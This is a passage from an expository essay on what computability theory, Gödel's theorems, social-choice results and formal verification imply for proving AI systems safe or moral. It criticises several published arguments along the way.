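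His own example shows that this doesn't follow. A program in the example counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule for change produces a new version that answers no input except possibly 0. No program is safe after such a change, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict with certainty that the next one won't be. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the current version is safe, but Rice's theorem already implies that.

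A different rule does lead to the conclusion he wants. Suppose the current version only prints the description of a Turing machine T and an input I, which is harmless whatever T and I are. Suppose also that the rule turns it into a program that runs T on I and then does harm. We know that every current version is safe, but no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will be.

Developers can avoid this by choosing a different rule for change. For example, a chess program could keep learning for years but pass every move through a fixed legality test that the learning process can't alter. The function it computes may never stop changing, but it will never make an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule can put a system outside his theorem, but with some loss of its capacity to improve itself. His conclusion about permanent certification therefore holds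 only for systems that can change themselves without restriction.

He also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. He overlooks that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Volunteers spent two years working out the five-state proof, and Coq then verified it mechanically.

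### Proofs written by machines

Alfonseca and colleagues considered whether formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification, could help with superintelligence. They thought it worked only for very restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. The labor involved was a large part of the difficulty. The seL4 operating-system kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C code, but verifying it took 20 person-years.

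Formal verification has since become much less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that pass these inputs to the libraries. They establish that, for every input under 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or the failure of an assertion, which is a check programmers write into their own code.

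There are more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup> such inputs, so no amount of testing could have established this. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker checks them. Mistakes by language models matter little as long as the checker is sound, meaning that it rejects faulty proofs.

Other groups are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. AI models guided by experts helped produce the proof.

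These results are consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns an algorithm that must succeed with every program. Claude had no guarantee of finding a proof for any of the libraries. It could also repair a bug and prove the new version correct, whereas an algorithm for Rice's problem has to judge each program as it stands. These libraries are ordinary software, however, and proofs about large neural networks raise further difficulties.

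### Memory safety and moral safety

A proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the property they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software". The library proofs also depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. If the model is wrong, we may learn little about a real computer from a correct proof.

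*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how a proof can be correct but worthless. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A moral guarantee could be empty in the same way. For example, a developer might prove that its machine never harms anyone who has read all of its source code. If nobody had read all of it, the proof would be correct even if the machine harmed people.

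Memory safety is relatively easy to specify. Roughly, it means a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for it. The definition refers only to the computer, applies to almost any program, and doesn't depend on anyone's values. Keles argues that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists.

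Whether a program harms a person depends even more on facts outside the machine. Engineers can specify that a pump delivering a painkiller never gives more than 10 millilitres an hour, and they can prove this about its software. To specify that it never harms the patient, they would need a model of the patient, since 5 millilitres may be dangerous for one person and 12 may be necessary for another. They could include weight, age and kidney function, but they couldn't use a proof checker to establish that the model was accurate and complete. They would also have to decide how much risk is worth taking to relieve severe pain, and two doctors who agree about all the medical facts may disagree about that.

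The impossibility proof avoids this work because it holds for any kind of harm a program can cause, so Alfonseca and colleagues can leave HarmHumans undefined. A proof that a machine is harmless needs a particular definition of harm and is only as good as that definition. Likewise, a proof that relies on J, the judge that Melo and colleagues assume, is only as good as J. A program that correctly judged the morality of every output would be an algorithm for the moral function, or at least for a large part of it. If developers use a trained language model as J instead, they can prove that the whole system does only things that the model classifies as acceptable.

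Engineers can still specify many limits that a machine should stay within. They can prove, for example, that a painkiller pump never exceeds the dose the doctor set and never sends the patient's records outside the hospital. But a pump that never switched on would satisfy both conditions and leave the patient in pain.

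## Gödel's theorems and systems of moral rules

To prove that every act of a machine was right, a developer would have to write all of morality as a formal system, with axioms and inference rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that formal systems of a certain kind always contain statements that they can neither prove nor disprove. Most moral codes don't meet the conditions of his theorems, so the theorems don't show that every moral code must leave some cases unsettled.

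### The two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. (This is a different sense of "complete" from the one that applies to checkers.)

The first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that no formal system is complete if it is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognise, and contains enough arithmetic. "Enough" means that the system can carry out any finite calculation with whole numbers, using addition and multiplication. Turing's result provides a short proof that such a system misses at least one truth:

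1. The run of a program that stops is a finite calculation. The system can therefore prove, for every program that stops, that it stops.
2. The system never proves that such a program runs forever, because it would then be inconsistent.
3. Suppose the system could also prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does. Given any program, we could run it and at the same time go through all the system's proofs in order of length. Eventually either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never will.
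4. This would decide the halting problem. So there is a program that runs forever although the system can't prove it.

Gödel's examples are true statements that are unprovable only in a particular system. One can always add such a statement as a new axiom, but the larger system meets the same conditions, so another truth is unprovable in it. A writer in The New York Review of Books described the examples as "true statements, that is, that cannot be proven", which is easy to misread because it doesn't mention the system.

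The second theorem applies to systems of this kind that include slightly more arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency. A moral code that met these conditions therefore couldn't prove, by its own rules, that it would never contradict itself about what someone ought to do. Such a proof would be no reason to trust the code anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. People can also prove a system's consistency using methods from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic in 1936.

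A system can be complete if it fails any one of the conditions. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves every statement. A system that takes every truth of arithmetic as an axiom is complete too, but no algorithm can tell which statements are its axioms. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable.

Alfred Tarski later proved the same for the real numbers, with multiplication as well as addition. Suppose a moral theory calculates each person's welfare from their money, using only addition and multiplication. Tarski's algorithm can then determine whether a budget can be divided among five people so that each stays above a certain level of welfare. So weighing benefits against harms does not by itself make a moral theory incomplete.

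### Which moral codes the theorems cover

The Ten Commandments come with no inference rules, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to them. The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén wrote a book about misapplying the theorems, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). He stressed that they show gaps only in what a system can prove about arithmetic. He wrote that the theorems allow a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats, provided that nobody could interpret its statements about these things as statements about whole numbers.

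A finite list of rules over finitely many facts has no gap of the kind Gödel found. Suppose a hospital ward has nine nurses and a rule that nobody works two nights in a row. Over a month of 30 nights, this rule amounts to 261 statements, one for each nurse and each pair of consecutive nights. A program can check any rota against all of them.

The ward's rules may still fail to cover a case, such as whether a nurse may bring her dog to work. This ordinary kind of gap exists because nobody thought of the case when writing the rules. The hospital can close all such gaps by adding one rule that allows whatever the other rules don't forbid.

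That solution works less well for a code that contains arithmetic. Suppose an act is forbidden if someone could prove from the other rules that it is. A search through the proofs would eventually confirm every prohibition, but it might never confirm that an act was allowed. The extra rule makes every act either forbidden or allowed, but for some such codes no algorithm could determine which in every case.

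Theories that include general claims about numbers, plans or programs are the most likely to meet Gödel's conditions. One such claim is that one should never adopt a plan if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If plans can be of any length and can include instructions such as "repeat until the money runs out", they can do whatever programs can, so a formal theory of all such plans may have to include a good deal of arithmetic.

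### A promise about an equation

The rule that people should keep their promises is one of the least disputed moral rules, and it is enough to produce an undecidable class of cases. Suppose Ann promises to pay Ben $100 if a certain equation has a solution in integers. She has no other obligations to him, so she ought to pay if and only if a solution exists.

If the equation is x<sup>2</sup> − 2y<sup>2</sup> = 1, Ann ought to pay, because x = 3 and y = 2 is a solution. If it is x<sup>2</sup> − 2y<sup>2</sup> = 3, she owes nothing, because it has no whole-number solution. When divided by 8, x<sup>2</sup> leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4, but 2y<sup>2</sup> + 3 leaves 3 or 5, so they can't be equal. If she had made her promise in 1960 about x<sup>3</sup> + y<sup>3</sup> + z<sup>3</sup> = 42, nobody could have told her whether she had to pay until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland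 found a solution in which each number has 17 digits.

No algorithm settles every promise of this form. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that an algorithm can translate any program P and input y into an equation that has a solution exactly when P stops on y. If Ann makes her promise about that equation, she ought to pay exactly when P stops. An algorithm that judged all such promises correctly would therefore decide the halting problem. This is a genuine reduction because it turns an arbitrary program into a moral case.

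Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal code with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, including that a certain equation has no solution. Suppose the code also requires people to keep their promises, and Ann has promised to pay only if this equation has a solution. She owes nothing, but the code can't prove it. If the equation did have a solution, a long enough search would find it and prove that she owed the money. The code can therefore prove every debt of this kind, but it can't always prove that someone owes nothing.

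There may still be a fact about whether Ann owes the money. Myhill (1952), in *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, warned that when a problem is unsolvable, we can't conclude that "yes" and "no" are both incorrect answers. Gödel and Church originally proved their theorems for systems in which "p or not p" is provable for every statement p.

The example has very little to do with promises. A cookery book with a recipe for every equation, each telling the reader to add salt if that equation had a solution, would be just as undecidable. Any subject inherits the undecidability of arithmetic if it has a rule of the form "if C, do A", where C can be any statement of this kind about whole numbers and no other rule requires A. The argument therefore can't show that ethics is especially resistant to computation. The moral part of the example is easy, because anyone who knew which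 equations had solutions could judge every one of Ann's promises immediately.

In practice, Ann and Ben would probably agree that she must pay once he shows her a solution. Checking a proposed solution takes only multiplication and addition, so they could always tell whether a payment was due. This is a different promise, because Ann may keep her money even if a solution exists. Courts accept a similar compromise when they require a claimant to prove a debt.

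### Logics of obligation

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. Its simplest version, propositional deontic logic, joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds an operator O for "it ought to be the case that". It has no symbols for "all" or "some". In the standard account, an ideal world is a possible world in which everyone does what they should, and there is always at least one. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world.

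This logic is decidable. If a statement made up of n parts is false in some arrangement of worlds, it is false in one with at most 2<sup>n</sup> worlds. A program can try all arrangements up to that size, although this may take a very long time.

A decidable logic is of little use if it misrepresents ordinary duties, and this one does. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. Write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". A natural translation of the first two sentences is O(g) and O(if g, then t), which together imply O(t). The last two are "if not g, then O(not t)" and "not g", which imply O(not t). No ideal world can contain both t and not t, so an ordinary lapse produces a contradiction in this logic.

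José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic of conditional obligations that avoids the problem, and later proved that it is decidable too. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) adds "all" and "some" to this logic, along with a treatment of words such as "I". No algorithm can decide the extended logic, since even the ordinary logic of "all" and "some" is undecidable.

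They used it to check an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who thought that anyone who acts is committed to a moral principle. Gewirth argued that an agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. The agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, and must therefore claim a right to both. He concluded that every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reconstructed the argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and found and corrected some minor faults in it. Another program, Nitpick, searched for counterexamples to proposed principles and refuted one using only two possible worlds. Neither program can settle every question in the logic, but a philosopher may only need to know whether one particular argument is valid. Isabelle can't establish that the premises are true, so critics who deny that needing something commits a person to claiming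 a right to it can still accept the whole formal proof.

Moral logics can also be undecidable without "all" and "some". STIT, short for "sees to it that", is a logic of what people bring about by their choices. If three people choose independently, we can picture their choices as a row, a column and a layer in a block of cells. Each cell contains the possible outcomes of one combination of choices. One person sees to it that a door is shut if it is shut in every cell of the row they chose, and two people do so together if it is shut in every cell where their choices meet. In 2008 Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved that if the logic covers three or more people and includes statements about groups, no algorithm can decide which statements hold in every such block.

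The proof depends on allowing people any number of options. If each of the three people had at most ten, there would be at most 1,000 cells, and the logic would be decidable. The undecidable question is whether a principle holds in every possible situation. But a machine can find out who brought about what in one situation with finitely many outcomes just by looking through the cells.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, partly because of undecidability in logic. Undecidability is a good reason for this conclusion if a perfect machine must know every valid principle about agency, but a much weaker one if the machine only has to judge the cases people bring to it, each with a finite description.

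### Myhill on beauty

Myhill also used mathematical logic to sort concepts into three kinds. Some, such as being an even number, are decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether the concept applies in any given case. For others, such as being provable in a formal system that contains enough arithmetic, a procedure can list all the instances but cannot decide every case. For the rest, such as truth in arithmetic, no procedure can even list all the instances. Myhill placed beauty in this last group.

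If moral goodness were in the same class as beauty, no code could generate all the good acts without also generating some that were not good, though people could keep improving their codes forever. McDowell similarly expects every moral code to run into counterexamples. One can prove a similar result for arithmetic. Given any program that lists only truths of arithmetic, an algorithm can construct a truth that the program leaves out. This works because statements about numbers can describe programs, including the one that produces the list. Nobody has found a comparable way to construct a beautiful poem that is missing from a program's list of beautiful poems.

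Another difficulty is that any finite set is decidable, including any set of the 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Beauty can therefore be undecidable only if it applies to works of unlimited length, including poems too long to read in a lifetime. Myhill's classification is best taken as an analogy. It shows that a concept can be definite even if no method recognises or produces its instances, but whether beauty or goodness is such a concept is an open question.

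### Goodness as uncomputability

Jongmin Baek's *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* makes a much bolder connection by defining good as uncomputability. Baek hopes to solve puzzles in population ethics, which concerns the morality of creating people. He knows that Gödel's theorem attracts cranks, and quotes a complaint that it "has really no applications". He credits this to Franzén, although his reference seems to be to a review of Franzén's book.

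In Baek's model a good action is an "arbitrary" Turing machine, but mathematicians don't use "arbitrary" for a kind of object. A pupil asked to draw an arbitrary triangle might draw one with sides of 3, 4 and 5. That triangle is specific, and no measurement could show that it is also arbitrary. Every Turing machine is specific in the same way, so "arbitrary" doesn't define a class of programs for an algorithm to recognise, and Baek's appeal to Rice's theorem fails. Running a Turing machine also can't produce the uncomputability that Baek values, because whatever a Turing machine computes is computable by definition.

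Baek's claim that badness is decidable but goodness is undecidable also fails if every action is either good or bad. As *Beyond the Turing threshold* (2026) explains, a method that settles whether something belongs to a computable set also settles whether it belongs to the set's complement, which contains everything outside it. Baek could reply that some actions are neither good nor bad, in which case badness could be decidable even if goodness were not. He thinks, for example, that giving a friend a birthday present provides only a "shallow" benefit.

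But he hasn't shown that badness is decidable. He describes a bad action as a machine that is supposed to solve the halting problem, and gives racism as an example because a racist reduces a person to a stereotype. If there is only one such machine, a program can recognise it by its text, but it is hard to see how one text could cover all the wrongs people do. If bad actions are instead all the programs that compute certain functions, Rice's theorem makes badness undecidable as well.

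Baek writes that his result upsets the intuition that a figure and its background convey the same information, and he compares it to Gödel's theorem. Such an asymmetry exists, but only for sets that are semi-decidable and not decidable. For example, a program can list all the programs that stop, but no program can list all those that run forever. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) states the general rule that a set whose members a program can list is decidable exactly when a program can also list everything outside it. Baek's position would be coherent if he claimed only that a program could list the bad actions and none could list the good ones, but he would still have to prove it.

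The same point about complements undermines Baek's solution to one of the puzzles. Many people think there is a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be good. Baek explains this by saying that we can predict harm but not "deep" benefit, the kind that comes from free action. Yet he defines a life as worth living if and only if it contains some deep benefit. A method that identified every life not worth living would therefore identify every life worth living, which he says is impossible. If people could recognise deep benefit when it occurred, the asymmetry would be reversed, because they could confirm that a life contained some but could never confirm, while the person was alive, that it would contain none.

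Prospective parents can rely on evidence of how children in similar circumstances usually fare, so they don't need an algorithm that works for all possible lives. An undecidability theorem about all lives wouldn't make that evidence worthless.

Baek also discusses Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He rejects one version of it because he holds that no amount of shallow benefit can outweigh any deep benefit. Parfit had already considered a similar view, that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much poorer ones, and that view doesn't depend on Turing machines. Baek's definition of good as uncomputability does lead to one conclusion of its own, "We want the Universe to end," because he treats uncomputability as information and information as entropy, which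 is greatest when the universe has run down completely.

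## Moral rankings that exist but cannot be computed

In the example of Ann's promise, the moral rule was trivial and the undecidable part was arithmetic. In other cases, the difficulty comes from the moral principles themselves. Each principle is short and hard to reject, and some ranking of the options satisfies them all, but nobody can write it down.

### Generations without end

Suppose humanity never dies out. Every policy then leads to an endless sequence of welfare levels, one for each generation, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). To choose between policies, a planner has to rank these sequences.

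Under the Pareto condition, one sequence of welfare levels is better than another if at least one generation is better off in it and none is worse off. Under anonymity, swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations makes a sequence neither better nor worse. Zame (2007) explains in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that anonymity expresses an old utilitarian ideal of equal regard for people living now and people not yet born.

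Take three sequences that are the same from the third generation on:

- A: 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …
- B: 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …
- C: 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …

A and B are equally good by anonymity, and C is better than B by the Pareto condition. So C is better than A, although the second generation is much worse off in C.

The two conditions leave many pairs unranked. Let D be ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and let E be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Total welfare is ½ higher in D after any odd number of generations and ½ higher in E after any even number. No finite number of swaps makes either sequence at least as good as the other for every generation.

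Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking, one that compares every pair of sequences, meets both conditions. He began with the partial ranking that the conditions produce and extended it using a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn had proved in 1930. If there were finitely many sequences, one could take the unranked pairs in turn, decide each one arbitrarily and add any rankings that followed from it. But there are too many endless sequences to put in a numbered list, so the lemma relies on the axiom of choice.

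The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. The rule "take the left one" picks a shoe from every pair, but the two socks in a pair are alike, so no such rule picks a sock. The axiom asserts that a selection exists even without a rule for making it.

### Why nobody can describe the ranking

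Zame proved that any complete ranking of this kind is extremely irregular. The simplest version of the proof allows only the welfare levels 0 and 1, and decides each generation's level by tossing a fair coin:

1. Suppose the ranking is regular enough for there to be a definite probability that one random sequence is better than another. Mathematicians call such a ranking measurable.
2. By anonymity, rearranging finitely many generations in either sequence doesn't affect which is better. A theorem of probability, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, implies that the probability in step 1 must be either 0 or 1.
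3. Each sequence has the same chance of being better than the other. Both chances can't be 1, so both are 0, and the two sequences are almost certainly equally good.
4. It follows that there is a fixed sequence Z to which almost every random sequence is equal in value.
5. Generate a random sequence, then change only the first generation's level, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The new sequence is just as random as the old one. Both are therefore almost certainly as good as Z, and so as good as each other.
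6. By the Pareto condition, one of them is better. This is a contradiction, so the ranking isn't measurable.

In 1970 Robert Solovay showed that the usual axioms of set theory don't prove that non-measurable sets exist unless they include the full axiom of choice, so Svensson had to rely on that axiom. Solovay also showed that even with the axiom, nobody can prove that a particular set defined by a formula is non-measurable. Zame concludes that nobody can prove that a particular ranking defined by a formula meets both conditions.

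This is slightly weaker than saying that no formula defines such a ranking. A formula does define one if we add an extra axiom to set theory, Gödel's axiom of constructibility. Most set theorists don't accept that axiom as true, and the formula would give a planner no method for comparing two policies anyway.

Zame also claimed that a ranking that respects anonymity must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in a correction with the same title as his article, but they confirm his results about measurability and definitions.

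Lauwers (2009) reached a similar conclusion without probability theory in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. He constructs a non-Ramsey set from any complete ranking that meets anonymity and a somewhat weaker Pareto condition. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Proving that such a collection exists also requires more than the usual axioms of set theory without choice. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) later proved, in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, that the complete rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than either non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

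Lauwers also shows what a planner would need to know to rank every pair. An ultrafilter sorts all sets of whole numbers into large and small ones. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. If no finite set is large, we can call one sequence better than another when its total welfare after n generations is higher for a large set of numbers n. D is then better than E if the set of odd numbers is large, and worse if the set of even numbers is large. We cannot determine which set is large from the two policies, and specifying an ultrafilter requires settling infinitely many such questions.

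### What a planner could use instead

A computer can't read an endless sequence to the end, so it needs a finite description, and almost all endless sequences have none. The sequences that people can describe are much easier to rank. Suppose every sequence eventually repeats a fixed pattern and all the levels are fractions. A program can compare the average welfare in the repeating parts and, if these are equal, compute the long-run average of one sequence's lead over the other in total welfare. D and E both average ½, and the lead alternates between ½ and −½, which averages zero, so they are equally good. This rule compares every pair of such sequences and meets both conditions.

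If any program may serve as a description, ranking the sequences runs into the halting problem. Let every generation in sequence F have welfare 0. In sequence G, generation n has welfare 1 if program P stops at exactly its nth step, and otherwise 0. By the Pareto condition, G is better than F exactly when P stops, so no algorithm ranks all such pairs. This difficulty doesn't involve the axiom of choice, because programs can be put in a numbered list and Svensson's extension can go through the pairs in order. The results of Zame and Lauwers therefore depend on including sequences that nobody could describe to a planner.

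A weaker Pareto condition also helps in some cases. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a condition under which a sequence must count as better only when no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that an explicit numerical formula then exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no series ordered like the positive and negative integers. The levels between 0 and 1 contain such a series (…, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, …), and in that case every complete ranking is non-constructive.

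The levels 1, 2, 3, … contain no such series. For these levels, Dubey and Laguzzi's formula ranks higher the sequence with fewer generations at level 1 or, if those numbers are equal, the one with fewer at level 2, and so on, but levels above the first one that occurs infinitely often don't affect the ranking. The formula therefore ranks 1, 2, 1, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 3, … as equally good, although every second generation is better off in the latter.

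A planner willing to leave some pairs unranked can keep both original conditions. Under the overtaking criterion, one of the explicit partial rankings Zame lists, one sequence is better than another if its total welfare eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount. C is better than A by this test because its total is 0.1 higher from the second generation on. The criterion does not rank D against E, or almost any pair of coin-toss sequences, because the lead keeps switching between the two. This is a serious gap in a theory of all possible futures, but it may rarely matter in choosing between two actual policies, because one of them might leave most later generations better off.

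Discounting ranks every pair with a formula. The formula multiplies each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a steady rate, and a program can compute the total to any accuracy from finitely many generations. But discounting violates anonymity. At 3% a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of about 2.6 million people 500 years from now. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

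The most direct reply is that there will probably be only finitely many people. If the number of generations is known, a planner can add up their welfare, which meets both conditions. If the number is unknown and has no upper limit, the planner has to average total welfare over the possible numbers of generations, and that average may not exist.

### Arrow's theorem with finitely many voters

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, is about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule must accept any rankings that people submit and meet three conditions:

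- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting on each pair fails because it may not produce a ranking. If one voter ranks the options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Arrow proved that every other rule also fails when the number of voters is finite.

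The conditions contradict each other, so every rule breaks at least one of them, whether or not it is computable. Three voters ranking three options, with ties allowed, can submit 2,197 different combinations of rankings, so any rule for them can be written as a table with 2,197 rows. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, notes that every rule for fixed, finite sets of people and options is computable for this reason.

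### Infinitely many voters

Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are consistent if there are infinitely many voters, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained why in 1972. A coalition is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) sets out their result that, under unanimity and independence, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. The overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive, so in a finite group one can keep shrinking them until only one person, the dictator, is left. In an infinite group, the shrinking may never end.

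Mihara showed that if the rule must be computable, there is again a dictator. He assumes that the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2, … and that for any two options, a program can compute how each voter ranks them. The rule must satisfy unanimity and independence. It counts as computable if, for each pair of options, an algorithm can take the programs describing the voters' preferences and determine whether the group prefers the first option to the second.

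The proof resembles the one about the railway switch. Suppose there is no dictator. Then every coalition that includes all but finitely many voters is decisive. For any program P, let voter n prefer x to y if P stops within n steps, and y to x otherwise. We can compute voter n's preference by running P for n steps. If P eventually stops, all but finitely many voters prefer x, so the group prefers x. If P never stops, every voter prefers y, so the group prefers y. An algorithm that computed the group's preference would therefore decide the halting problem.

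Whether a computable rule without a dictator exists depends on which coalitions the rule has to deal with. Eastaugh points out that one exists if every coalition either is finite or leaves out only finitely many voters. This rule adopts any preference shared by all but finitely many members of the group. He also constructs a society with a simpler family of coalitions than Mihara's in which any rule without a dictator could still be used to solve the halting problem.

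*Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (Mihara, 1999) gives a voting rule that is easy to describe but that no program can apply. Mihara goes through a list of all the coalitions whose membership a program can decide, and accepts a coalition if infinitely many of its members also belong to every coalition accepted so far. The group prefers x to y if the voters who prefer x to y form an accepted coalition. A machine could apply this rule if it had an "oracle", an imaginary device that could tell whether any given program stops on only finitely many inputs. The rule is therefore far more definite than a complete ranking of endless sequences, which nobody can specify even with such a device.

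No election has infinitely many voters, but Mihara suggests a case where finitely many people can count as infinitely many voters because there are infinitely many possible states of the world. An agency asks a panel of experts how to regulate a new drug, and each expert ranks the policies for every possible combination of benefits and harms. Each expert in each state counts as a separate voter. If one of these voters were a dictator, the agency would have to follow one expert's ranking for one possible state, whatever the other experts said and however unlikely that state was.

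The agency could avoid this by estimating how likely each state is and how much is at stake in it. Mihara considers it an advantage that his framework needs no probabilities, but a regulator would hardly want to ignore them. Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose two people prefer x because it spares them a headache, and a third prefers y because she would lose a leg under x. The rule would receive the same information if she were avoiding a headache and the other two were each avoiding the loss of a leg. Arrow's and Mihara's theorems don't apply to a moral theory that compares gains and losses between people, as utilitarianism does.

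### When there is no expected value

Such a theory usually relies on expected utility, which was undefined in Hale's example of a Cauchy distribution. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, shows that the problem also affects anyone who gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about how the world will respond to an action. If their utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every untried action is undefined.

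The proof uses a sequence related to the busy beaver numbers. De Blanc numbers all the hypotheses and assumes that their probabilities, which may shrink further down the list, always stay above some positive computable function. The largest outcome predicted by the first n hypotheses exceeds any given computable function of n for infinitely many n. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum of probability times utility, so the sum does not converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to agents that act repeatedly.

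The proof relies on uncomputable growth, but here too there is no expected value to compute.

Expected utility always exists if utility is bounded, but then once a rescue has saved enough people, saving another billion must count for almost nothing. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that bounding utility changes how we rank even finite outcomes just to solve a technical problem about infinite ones. He proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values. In the St Petersburg gamble, there is a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which Ord's method sets equal to an infinite number ω. Doubling all the prizes gives 2ω, so the doubled gamble is better, as one would expect.

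The method works less well for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. The sum is positive if the odd numbers count as a large set and negative if the even numbers do. The ultrafilter used to define the hyperreal numbers determines which set counts as large, but nobody can specify one completely, so Ord accepts only conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter. He therefore leaves open whether this sum is greater than zero, though he can say that adding 7 to one term makes it exactly 7 greater.

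## How much time and memory moral reasoning takes

No real machine has to rank endless futures or count infinitely many votes, and every real machine has a fixed amount of memory. A common reply to arguments from the halting problem relies on this limit on memory. If n bits record everything about the machine's state, including its place in its program, the machine can be in at most 2<sup>n</sup> states. When it receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. A machine still running after 2<sup>n</sup> steps must have returned to an earlier state, so we can decide whether it will ever stop by running it until it either stops or repeats a state.

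The checker can avoid recording every state by running two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine is in a loop, the fast copy will eventually catch up with the slow one, and the two will be in the same state. If the machine has sensors, the checker has to follow every reading they could give, but there are still at most 2<sup>n</sup> states to visit. So the railway's robot could, in principle, settle the case of any real control unit.

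The wait may be very long. A memory of 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters, has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> states. At a billion steps a second, a machine could take 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years to go through them, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. A phone has many billions of bits, so real machines still face a limit, but it is one of time.

Sometimes there is a much quicker way to find out whether a program will stop than running it. A program that counts from zero to the largest binary number with 100 digits and then stops would run for trillions of years, but anyone who reads its code can see that it will stop. Complexity theorists therefore study how long the best method takes, which may be far less time than the obvious one.

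### Solving and checking

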